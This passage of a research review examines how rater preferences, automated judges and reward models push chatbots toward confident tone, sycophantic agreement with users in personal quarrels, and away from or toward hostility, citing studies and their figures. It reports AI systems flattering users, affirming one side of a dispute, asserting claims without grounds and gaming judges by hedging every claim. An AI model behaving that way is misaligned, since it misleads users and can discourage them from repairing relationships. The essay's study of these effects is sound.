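Developers also use chatbots as judges in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), chatbots scored job interview answers, giving hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276.

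The bias persisted in models widely used in 2026. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each in a confident and a cautious style, without changing the content. Six chatbots reviewed each version separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of papers and the cautious version higher for 6 percent. The figures were 20 and 8 percent for GPT-5.5, and 36 and 27 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The remaining papers were ties.

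The average difference in score was small, at 4.6 against 4.2 out of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it mattered for papers near the pass mark. That model would have accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 percent only in their cautious one. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three of these chatbots, whereas removing emphatic words had a smaller effect. This matches the earlier finding that hedges lower scores while emphasis raises them only slightly. However, the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers, so a single "probably" may lower a score much less.

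The effect of an assertive tone also depends on how a developer prompts the judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate sound more assertive shifted verdicts by 8 to 14 percentage points under one prompting method and by at most 2 points under another. The evidence still doesn't cover the reward models inside commercial chatbots, which outsiders cannot test in this way.

### Is the confidence earned?

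Defenders of ordinary preference data can reply that confidence is often a fair signal of knowledge. People who know a subject speak plainly about it, and a reader who asks for the capital of Peru gains nothing from the hedge in "it may be Lima". Even the ideal ranking that Fein and colleagues use puts a direct correct answer above a hedged one.

A chatbot can also hedge every claim with "perhaps" so that it is never flatly wrong, but then the reader cannot tell which claims to doubt. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to describe images, treats this as a way to cheat an automated judge. Its method allows some hedges, depending on the length of the description, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above the allowance, so five extra hedges leave about 61 percent of the reward.

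A hedge is useful when it appears on claims that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people who could accept or reject an AI partner's contributions. When the researchers hedged only the incorrect contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the system chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct contributions, and acceptance of those fell from 87 to 49 percent. The differences in this second test were not statistically significant, but they suggest that misplaced hedges lead people to reject correct contributions.

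Raters who trust a confident tone may be misled, because chatbots can sound confident without good grounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations of whether political statements were true sounded with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability it assigned to its verdict being right. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations were far too assertive when internal certainty was low.

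More accurate internal estimates alone would not solve this. DeVilling imagines a chatbot that is 70 percent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, but if it states every answer without saying how sure it is, a trusting reader ends up with 15 false beliefs. The reply about earned confidence is therefore right about what raters should reward, but it does not show that chatbots' confidence is earned.

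### Firm replies in a quarrel

Evidence that raters reward certainty does not show that they reward provocation, because a reply can be assertive without being inflammatory. Hosking and colleagues asked about harmful or offensive content, but under 1 percent of replies contained any, too few to show how raters respond to it.

Tests of automated judges suggest that heated language may even lower an answer's score. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had a model rewrite answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The change in tone swayed chatbots from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least as much as it had those from 2024. Among judges that output only a probability for each option, a typical judge's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent when the better of two answers had the emotional tone, so emotion counted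 heavily against an answer. The result pools all four tones, and the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

A firm reply can even calm a dispute, as the blunt advice to the woman barred from her sister's wedding might. But a firm reply does harm when the chatbot has no basis for it. A chatbot is usually given only one side of a quarrel, and if it states as fact that an absent husband is manipulative, it may turn the user's suspicion into a conviction. A bias towards confident replies could therefore help or hurt, depending on what the chatbot asserts.

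### Matching the tone of both replies

One remedy is to ensure that the two replies in each comparison sound equally sure. Suppose that a reply's score is its quality q plus a bonus b for each unit of assertiveness s. The gap between replies 1 and 2 is then

(q₁ − q₂) + b(s₁ − s₂).

If both replies are equally assertive, the second term is zero whatever the value of b, so the rater's choice contains no information about b and training on it doesn't push b up or down. A reward model built on a language model that already disfavours hedges may therefore continue to disfavour them.

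*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained with harmful advice, set the length and amount of hedging for whole batches of replies. In 1,000 medical pairs, the chosen replies averaged 5.76 hedging words and the rejected ones 5.85. The control set of ordinary advice was less balanced, with an average of 6.05 in the chosen replies and 4.43 in the rejected ones.

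Fein and colleagues have a repair for reward models that are already finished. They record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for many hedged and direct answers, and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, as a direction p. For each new reply with activity h, they subtract the part that lies along p before the model calculates a score:

h − (p · h)p.

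After this, hedging a correct answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent. The models still favoured direct answers when they could rank the answers correctly, but mostly favoured hedged ones when they could not.

Matched pairs cannot teach a chatbot when doubt is appropriate, because that requires pairs in which the reply that admits ignorance is preferred for a good reason. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the preferred reply declines to answer whenever the supplied legal documents cannot support an answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) scores whether a reply's confidence fits its correctness, separately from how well it follows instructions.

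### Paying for "I don't know"

The other remedy changes the reward itself. Where an answer key exists, developers often give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score worse than an admission of ignorance. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

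p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). At L = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, at L = 5 it is about 83 percent and at L = 100 it is about 99 percent. A chatbot that is 70 percent sure should answer at L = 1, where it can expect 0.4, and abstain at L = 5, where it can expect −0.8.

Telling a model about the penalty did little. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models and values of L up to 100, the models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of answers wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also found that stating the scoring rule barely changed how open models behaved, although it cites earlier work in which frontier models did abstain more as penalties rose.

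Training with the reward worked much better. On logic puzzles, training a small model with a penalty of L = 1 cut its wrong answers from about 15 percent to below 2 percent. The model abstained on about 60 percent of hard puzzles but only 10 percent of easier ones. On harder maths problems, raising L from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent. That model abstained on 34 percent of problems, so its right answers fell from 88.6 percent to about 63 percent. A milder penalty of L = 1 reduced its wrong answers to 6.25 percent and kept 87.6 percent right.

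Too high a penalty can stop a model from answering at all, as happened on the logic puzzles at L = 20. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) explains that this depends on how fast the model learns. A model that began with 70 percent accuracy on school maths faced a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent accuracy. It passed that threshold within 40 training steps and still answered 94 percent of problems at the end. When the penalty raised the threshold to 90 percent, the model reached only 77 to 80 percent accuracy and stopped answering within 80 steps. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, because without it the model refused far too often.

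All of this requires someone to know the right answer. The reward could teach a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know how much notice a landlord must give a tenant. But developers have no correct answer to check against when the question is whether a sister acted out of jealousy, so they have to rely on the judgement of people who may mistake confidence for knowledge.

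## The view that users reward being told they are right

The third view is that training chatbots on users' reactions teaches them to take the user's side in a quarrel. A user who describes a quarrel and then rates the reply is a party to it, unlike a paid rater who reads about it afterwards. The replies can be polite and sympathetic, but the harm comes after the chat, when someone who has just been told they did nothing wrong decides not to apologise.

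A filter for hostile language would not catch the gentle reply in the wedding example, which advised the woman to wait for an apology. The view holds only if replies like this make repair less likely, users prefer them, and that preference is strong enough to show up in the data used to train reward models. The evidence is good for the first two conditions but mixed for the third, where the results depend heavily on who does the judging.

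### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the chatbots affirmed what the poster had done in 51 percent of cases on average.

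Across all the tests, the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, although the wording suggests a proportional increase. Part of the evidence comes from 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, where human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The advice figures leave out replies that took no clear position, and a typical chatbot took a clear position on only 885 of the requests.

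Reddit readers have their own prejudices, so a chatbot that disagrees with them may be applying a different standard. To avoid this problem, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took posts about 1,591 conflicts whose writers Reddit readers had judged not at fault. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, then asked chatbots for a verdict on each version. On average, the chatbots judged both people not at fault in 48 percent of conflicts.

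Some of the cases in which a chatbot told both people they were not at fault may be defensible, because a retelling can make the other person look better and sometimes neither person is to blame. But the rate ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22 percent. Differences that large suggest siding with the user depends on how a developer trains a chatbot. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

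### What affirmation does to a quarrel

For the *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. Readers had blamed the poster in each conflict, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions, wrote a message to the other person, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

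The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
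| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right was about 25 percent higher after affirmation, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10 percent lower. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people hold firmer opinions about quarrels they have had. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) with the same title covered only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants. It gave 50 percent as the headline figure for affirmation, so both sets of numbers are in circulation.

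The letters that participants wrote to the other person showed the same pattern. After criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after affirmation. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from affirmation discouraging people from making amends and how much from criticism encouraging them. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who felt justified afterwards may have been right, and an apology from them would not have been a better outcome. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether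 they later made up.

Even so, the experiments show that one short conversation can change how people see their own conflicts. That change is a more direct measure of the harm at issue than the number of hostile words in the reply.

### Why wording made no difference

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, which were either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Replies in either tone could affirm or criticise. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A study of 804 people could have missed a small effect, but affirmation moved the same ratings by one to two points.

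Many of the easiest corrections to a chatbot concern its manner, but these would do little about the effects of affirmation. Training a reward model to penalise rudeness would not help, since a courteous reply can affirm the user as strongly as a rude one. Removing gushing language would not help much either, because a plain statement that the user acted reasonably would still make them less inclined to apologise.

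The result is also encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot can disagree warmly without losing the benefit of disagreeing. It could tell the woman barred from her sister's wedding that her hurt is understandable and that she should still apologise. A measure that counts all warmth as flattery would wrongly penalise this reply.

In the second experiment, participants gave lower ratings for quality and trust to replies labelled as coming from an AI, but those replies influenced their view of the conflict just as much. Many participants called the affirming chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. A user who thinks they have consulted a neutral party may feel more entitled to wait for the other person's apology.

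### Do users choose it?

Each participant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues dealt with only one kind of adviser. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a direct comparison. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

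People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. The preference is real but far from universal, and it seems to be more for company than for advice. Developers might get a different winner if they asked users which chatbot gave the best advice instead of which one they wanted to talk to again.

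Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own or act against their values. In one recurring pattern, the chatbot called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. When users submitted feedback, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these effects.

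That comparison includes many conversations that aren't about quarrels, and users who rate replies may differ from those who don't. A harsh judgement of a partner can also be correct. But the finding is consistent with the experiments, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of the signals used to train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew because it was too flattering.

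Rewarding a model for further messages might encourage provocation, such as the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Those farewells drew more messages but made people more inclined to quit the app, whereas affirmation raised ratings, trust and the intention to return. A company that replaced message counts with ratings or retention to avoid rewarding provocation could therefore end up rewarding affirmation more strongly.

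### Early evidence from preference data

None of this shows what is in the datasets that developers use to train reward models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first influential attempt to find out. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning:

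P(A beats B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight, estimated from the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. In the same data, truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

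In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, though for the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the falsehood, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered a belief they already had.

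Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects when they used this reward model to steer a chatbot. Of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, two decreased with best-of-n sampling and two increased during reinforcement learning. The study gave good reason to suspect preference data of encouraging sycophancy, but it dealt far more with general requests and factual errors than with quarrels.

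In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies, using 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM) and 10,000 reply pairs from HH-RLHF. An automated judge marked whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided giving direct guidance, or accepted the user's account of the situation without question.

| Share of replies that | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
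|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoid direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accept the user's account | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small. The third measure, which comes closest to capturing whether a reply takes the user's side, shows no significant difference. On this evidence, the datasets reward a gentle manner more clearly than they reward agreement.

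Two later papers strengthen that suspicion. *FIGS* (2026) notes that the validation measure flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to Reddit conflicts to sound more open to the other person's view without changing the conclusions. The rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic. Since warm and neutral wording had the same effect on people's judgement in the *Science* experiment, these measures partly capture harmless warmth.

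The second row also seems to conflict with the finding that raters reward confidence. They could both be true if people dislike a hedge on a fact but dislike being told how to run their lives even more. Nobody has tested this explanation on these datasets.

### Agreement that the user deserves

A more basic difficulty is that users are often right, and when they are, a rater who prefers agreement is rewarding accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a model judge both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each reply agreed with it. The model rated replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

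They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two replies. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies, which the researchers split into pairs. The margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

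| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

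Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This is the main reply to the third view, and it is persuasive for the datasets as a whole. A reward model that learns from these datasets to agree with users would often be learning to agree with true statements.

They also counted replies that agreed with the user when they should have challenged them. Preferred replies did this more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The gaps are small partly because in most pairs either both replies wrongly agreed or neither did. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred reply wrongly agreed in 8.8 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 6.4 percent. So when exactly one reply wrongly agreed, raters chose it 58 percent of the time. The same calculation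 gives 55 percent for Chatbot Arena and 50 percent for Community Alignment.

A 58 to 42 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.32, larger than the gap of 0.20 in the earlier example of blunt wording. The chosen replies may also have been longer or better written, so the split does not show that raters chose them for agreeing. The labels are uncertain too, since pairs of automated graders gave the same answer only 71 to 78 percent of the time when judging whether a reply wrongly agreed. Still, all three graders found the preferred replies more agreeable overall in every dataset.

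The reply is weakest on quarrels. Most of what people say about a quarrel is neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The study labels claims "contested" when reasonable people differ on them. The margin in favour of agreement was as large for contested moral and interpersonal claims as for valid factual ones in HH-RLHF, and larger in Chatbot Arena. Raters favoured agreement on these contested claims, even though a good adviser would probably ask how the other person saw the quarrel.

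### Who is doing the judging

The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For these, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment.

The annotation set-up is a plausible explanation. A Chatbot Arena voter is a real user who may have a stake in the answer and is not asked to set personal feelings aside. Someone who has written an unfair account of a colleague can vote for the reply that accepts it. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the user, so they lost nothing when a reply corrected a bad claim. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have encouraged its annotators to think about what makes a good reply.

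The pattern for stakes fits this account. As the potential harm from wrong agreement rose from low to high, the overall margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers seem to have become more wary of agreement when it could do harm, while users seem to have favoured it more, perhaps because they care most about the subjects with the highest stakes.

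But the datasets differ in much more than who judged the replies. Factual claims appear in 92 percent of HH-RLHF examples. Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 13 percent of HH-RLHF examples, compared with 18 percent in Chatbot Arena and 30 percent in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. The two replies in each of its pairs usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written. In Community Alignment, nearly 70 percent of pairs were tied, so annotators had fewer chances to reward or punish agreement.

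Language does not explain the contrast, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. Chance may explain some of it. Each margin for a particular kind of claim comes from more than 100 pairs, but for a group close to that minimum the margin of error would be around 15 points. Three of the Meta study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, which had the best result, but that near-zero result held up when the study used other companies' models as graders.

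The Chatbot Arena figure is suggestive evidence that people reward agreement most when the dispute is their own. An experiment in which users and outsiders judged the same pairs of replies to the same quarrels could settle this, but no one has run one yet. However, Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid claim but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, with a margin of −3.5 points.

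### Sycophancy before preference training

Human choices may not be the main source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated judges told to reward supportiveness can also teach models to agree with users, and some sycophancy is present before either human choices or automated judges are used in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it shows the social kinds of sycophancy that *ELEPHANT* measures.

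After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model's score was at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the social test, the models scored 41 to 53 percent before fine-tuning, 75 to 84 percent after it, and 74 to 88 percent after preference training.

The social test has the same problem with warmth, so some of that jump may come from models learning ordinary politeness. The raw models already accepted the user's assumptions at a high rate, and that rate changed little in most of them. This tendency may come from the text they first learned from, or from the basic task of continuing whatever a person has written.

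This is a serious objection to blaming preference data for most of the sycophancy in these models, but it does not rule out that the data contributes. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and preferred replies showed more of it than rejected ones in all three models' datasets. Much of the fine-tuning text also came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training themselves. A developer that corrected only its own preference data could still pass on sycophancy that another company's users had rewarded.

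## The view that preference data mostly penalise hostility

Raters who compare two replies to the same message usually reject the one that insults somebody. According to the fourth view, this dislike, which developers' instructions reinforce, outweighs any appeal that provocation has, so reward models learn to score hostile replies lower and chatbots become milder.

People who hold this view can accept that raters overrate confidence and agreement. They can also accept that counting further messages favours rude replies, as the BlenderBot signals may have done, because people sometimes answer a reply they would never have chosen. They reject only the claim that people who judge replies generally prefer provocative ones.

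### What raters turn down

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for signs of hostility in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected replies. They ran a sample through Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. Nearly all replies in both groups scored close to zero, but high scores were more common among the rejected ones. They also checked emotional tone and found joy in most replies of both kinds, with slightly more joy and love among the chosen replies and slightly more anger among the rejected ones.

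These differences are in the direction the view predicts, but they are tiny. The correlation between being chosen and having positive sentiment was 0.017, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most sentiment scores were near one of the two extremes. If all of them were, this correlation would mean that positive replies were at most 1.7 percentage points more common among the chosen ones. The correlation for polite phrases was −0.007, so they were no more common in chosen replies.

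The overlap may be partly an artefact. Each record in HH-RLHF contains a whole conversation, and the two records in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. Oprea and Bâra give average lengths of 956 characters for chosen replies and 940 for rejected ones, but the final replies in their printed examples run to roughly 100 to 400 characters, so the averages look more like the lengths of whole conversations. If the toxicity and sentiment scores also cover whole conversations, the shared text would make the chosen and rejected replies look more alike than they are.

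Another of their experiments suggests that toxicity does affect the choice. They trained a reward model to predict which reply had won, and it was right in 72 percent of test pairs from the text alone. Adding a toxicity score for each reply raised this to 78 percent, the largest gain from any of the four features they tried. ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.74 to 0.80. A feature that barely separates winning from losing replies can help this much if it determines the winner in a minority of pairs, or if its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. Oprea and Bâra favour the second explanation.

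Even raters who always pick the less toxic reply will sometimes choose a hostile one, because both replies can be hostile. In one pair, a user asks for pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop, while the chosen one suggests finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone. Both ideas are cruel, and the rater may have picked the one they found less disgusting.

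The training method affects what a model learns from such a pair. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the toxicity of models' completions of about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell after training on comparisons, but the changes were not significant. The paper explains that fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the chosen replies, including toxic ones, whereas comparisons push it away from the rejected reply, which is usually the more toxic of the two. The fourth view relies on this mechanism, but its effect in this experiment was small.

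### Hostility on request

Unlike contractors, visitors to Chatbot Arena aren't told what to reject, so their votes are a better guide to people's own preferences. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Gemini model to sort the site's replies into five tones and calculated how often each tone beat the others.

| Tone of the reply | Beats a neutral reply | Beats a negative reply |
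|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% |
| Positive | 59% | 71% |
| Neutral | – | 64% |
| Negative | 36% | – |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% |

Friendly replies did best, as the fourth view predicts. The exception is that very negative replies, which are angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive, beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. Of the five tones, this is the closest to inflammatory. Chen and colleagues suspect that users had asked for it, with requests such as "Roast me". Very negative replies still lost to very positive ones 57 percent of the time.

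Replies with a negative tone lost to those with every other tone, including very negative, but the category includes slightly dismissive replies, so some voters may have been rejecting unhelpfulness rather than hostility. In a statistical model that also accounted for length and formatting, a negative tone had a small penalty of −0.043 and a very negative tone almost none, at −0.003. Both are far smaller than the length bonus of 0.238. Voters on this site therefore favour cheerful replies more clearly than they penalise angry ones.

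*What's In My Human Feedback?* fits the view less well. It breaks the differences between paired replies into features that a person can name, then identifies which ones predict the rater's choice. Preferences varied considerably across seven datasets. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while the raters behind HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked both. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reversing the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance, which suggests that the original votes had made the model considerably less safe.

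Reward models seem to learn the preference for obedience easily. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 portions of PRISM and of Community Alignment, and compared its predictions for pairs it had and had not seen in training. On unseen pairs, it relied heavily on length and on whether a reply did what the user asked. It did much worse when the preferred reply was a refusal, and got such pairs right mainly by memorising them. Measures of sycophancy contributed little to its performance.

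If the woman barred from her sister's wedding asked for a cruel message to send, the obedient reply would be hostile. A voter who doesn't enjoy cruelty could still prefer it to a refusal because it did what she asked. The fourth view is therefore convincing about hostility that nobody asked for, but much less convincing when an angry user wants help attacking someone.

### A reward model trained on Reddit votes

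Most people who vote on a comment in a Reddit dispute are watching rather than taking part, and a witty insult can win their votes. If votes reward hostility anywhere, they should do so on Reddit.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on these votes. They collected about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, leaving out explicit content and non-English comments. They removed the community's name, the author and the time of posting, then laid out each thread as a chat, with the post as the user's message and the comment as the chatbot's reply.

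A comment counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it answers, so a reply to a comment with 200 points needs 80. Scott and Roberts chose a relative threshold because 80 points may be a high score in a small community and an ordinary one in a large community. The label still depends on more than a reply's appeal. A reply posted hours after the comment it answers may have fewer readers, and a mediocre reply to an unpopular comment passes easily.

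The reward model is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. It reads the post, the parent and some competing replies, and estimates the probability that a comment is rewarding. It classified 70.8 percent of unseen comments correctly. If the two labels are about equally common, guessing would get 50 percent, so the model had learned something about what earns votes.

Scott and Roberts then used this probability as the reward in PPO. They trained each of six language models twice, once on ordinary chats from the public UltraChat collection and once on Reddit threads. The two runs used the same reward model and differed only in the conversations. In the table, lower toxicity scores and truthfulness scores closer to zero are better.

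| Model | Toxicity before | – ordinary chats | – Reddit threads | Truthfulness before | – ordinary chats | – Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
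| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

When models were trained on ordinary chats, toxicity fell in five of the six and barely changed in LLaMA-8B. When they were trained on Reddit threads, it rose in three of the six. The reward built from Reddit votes did not consistently make models more toxic, which is evidence against the idea that it generally favours provocation. However, Scott and Roberts did not train any models on the same ordinary chats with a different reward, so training on polite conversations might have lowered toxicity whatever the reward was.

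They attribute the worse results with Reddit threads to direct exposure to toxic text. But in PPO a model writes its own replies rather than imitating the thread it is given. Another possibility is that voters favour replies that match the tone of the conversation, so a cutting reply scores well in a hostile thread. This would matter for quarrels, because an angry user sets a hostile tone from the first message. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

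The reward did clearer harm to truthfulness, which fell in all six models trained on ordinary chats. The test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, so Scott and Roberts doubt that the models had simply forgotten facts. They conclude that the votes themselves favour appealing falsehoods over accuracy.

They write in their summary that factuality fell under every condition, but their figures show that it rose for the three Pythia models trained on Reddit threads. The two smaller models started with quite different scores and finished with almost exactly the same one. One explanation is that training damaged both models and left them producing similar, uninformative text. If so, the fall in their toxicity after training on Reddit threads is not an improvement either.

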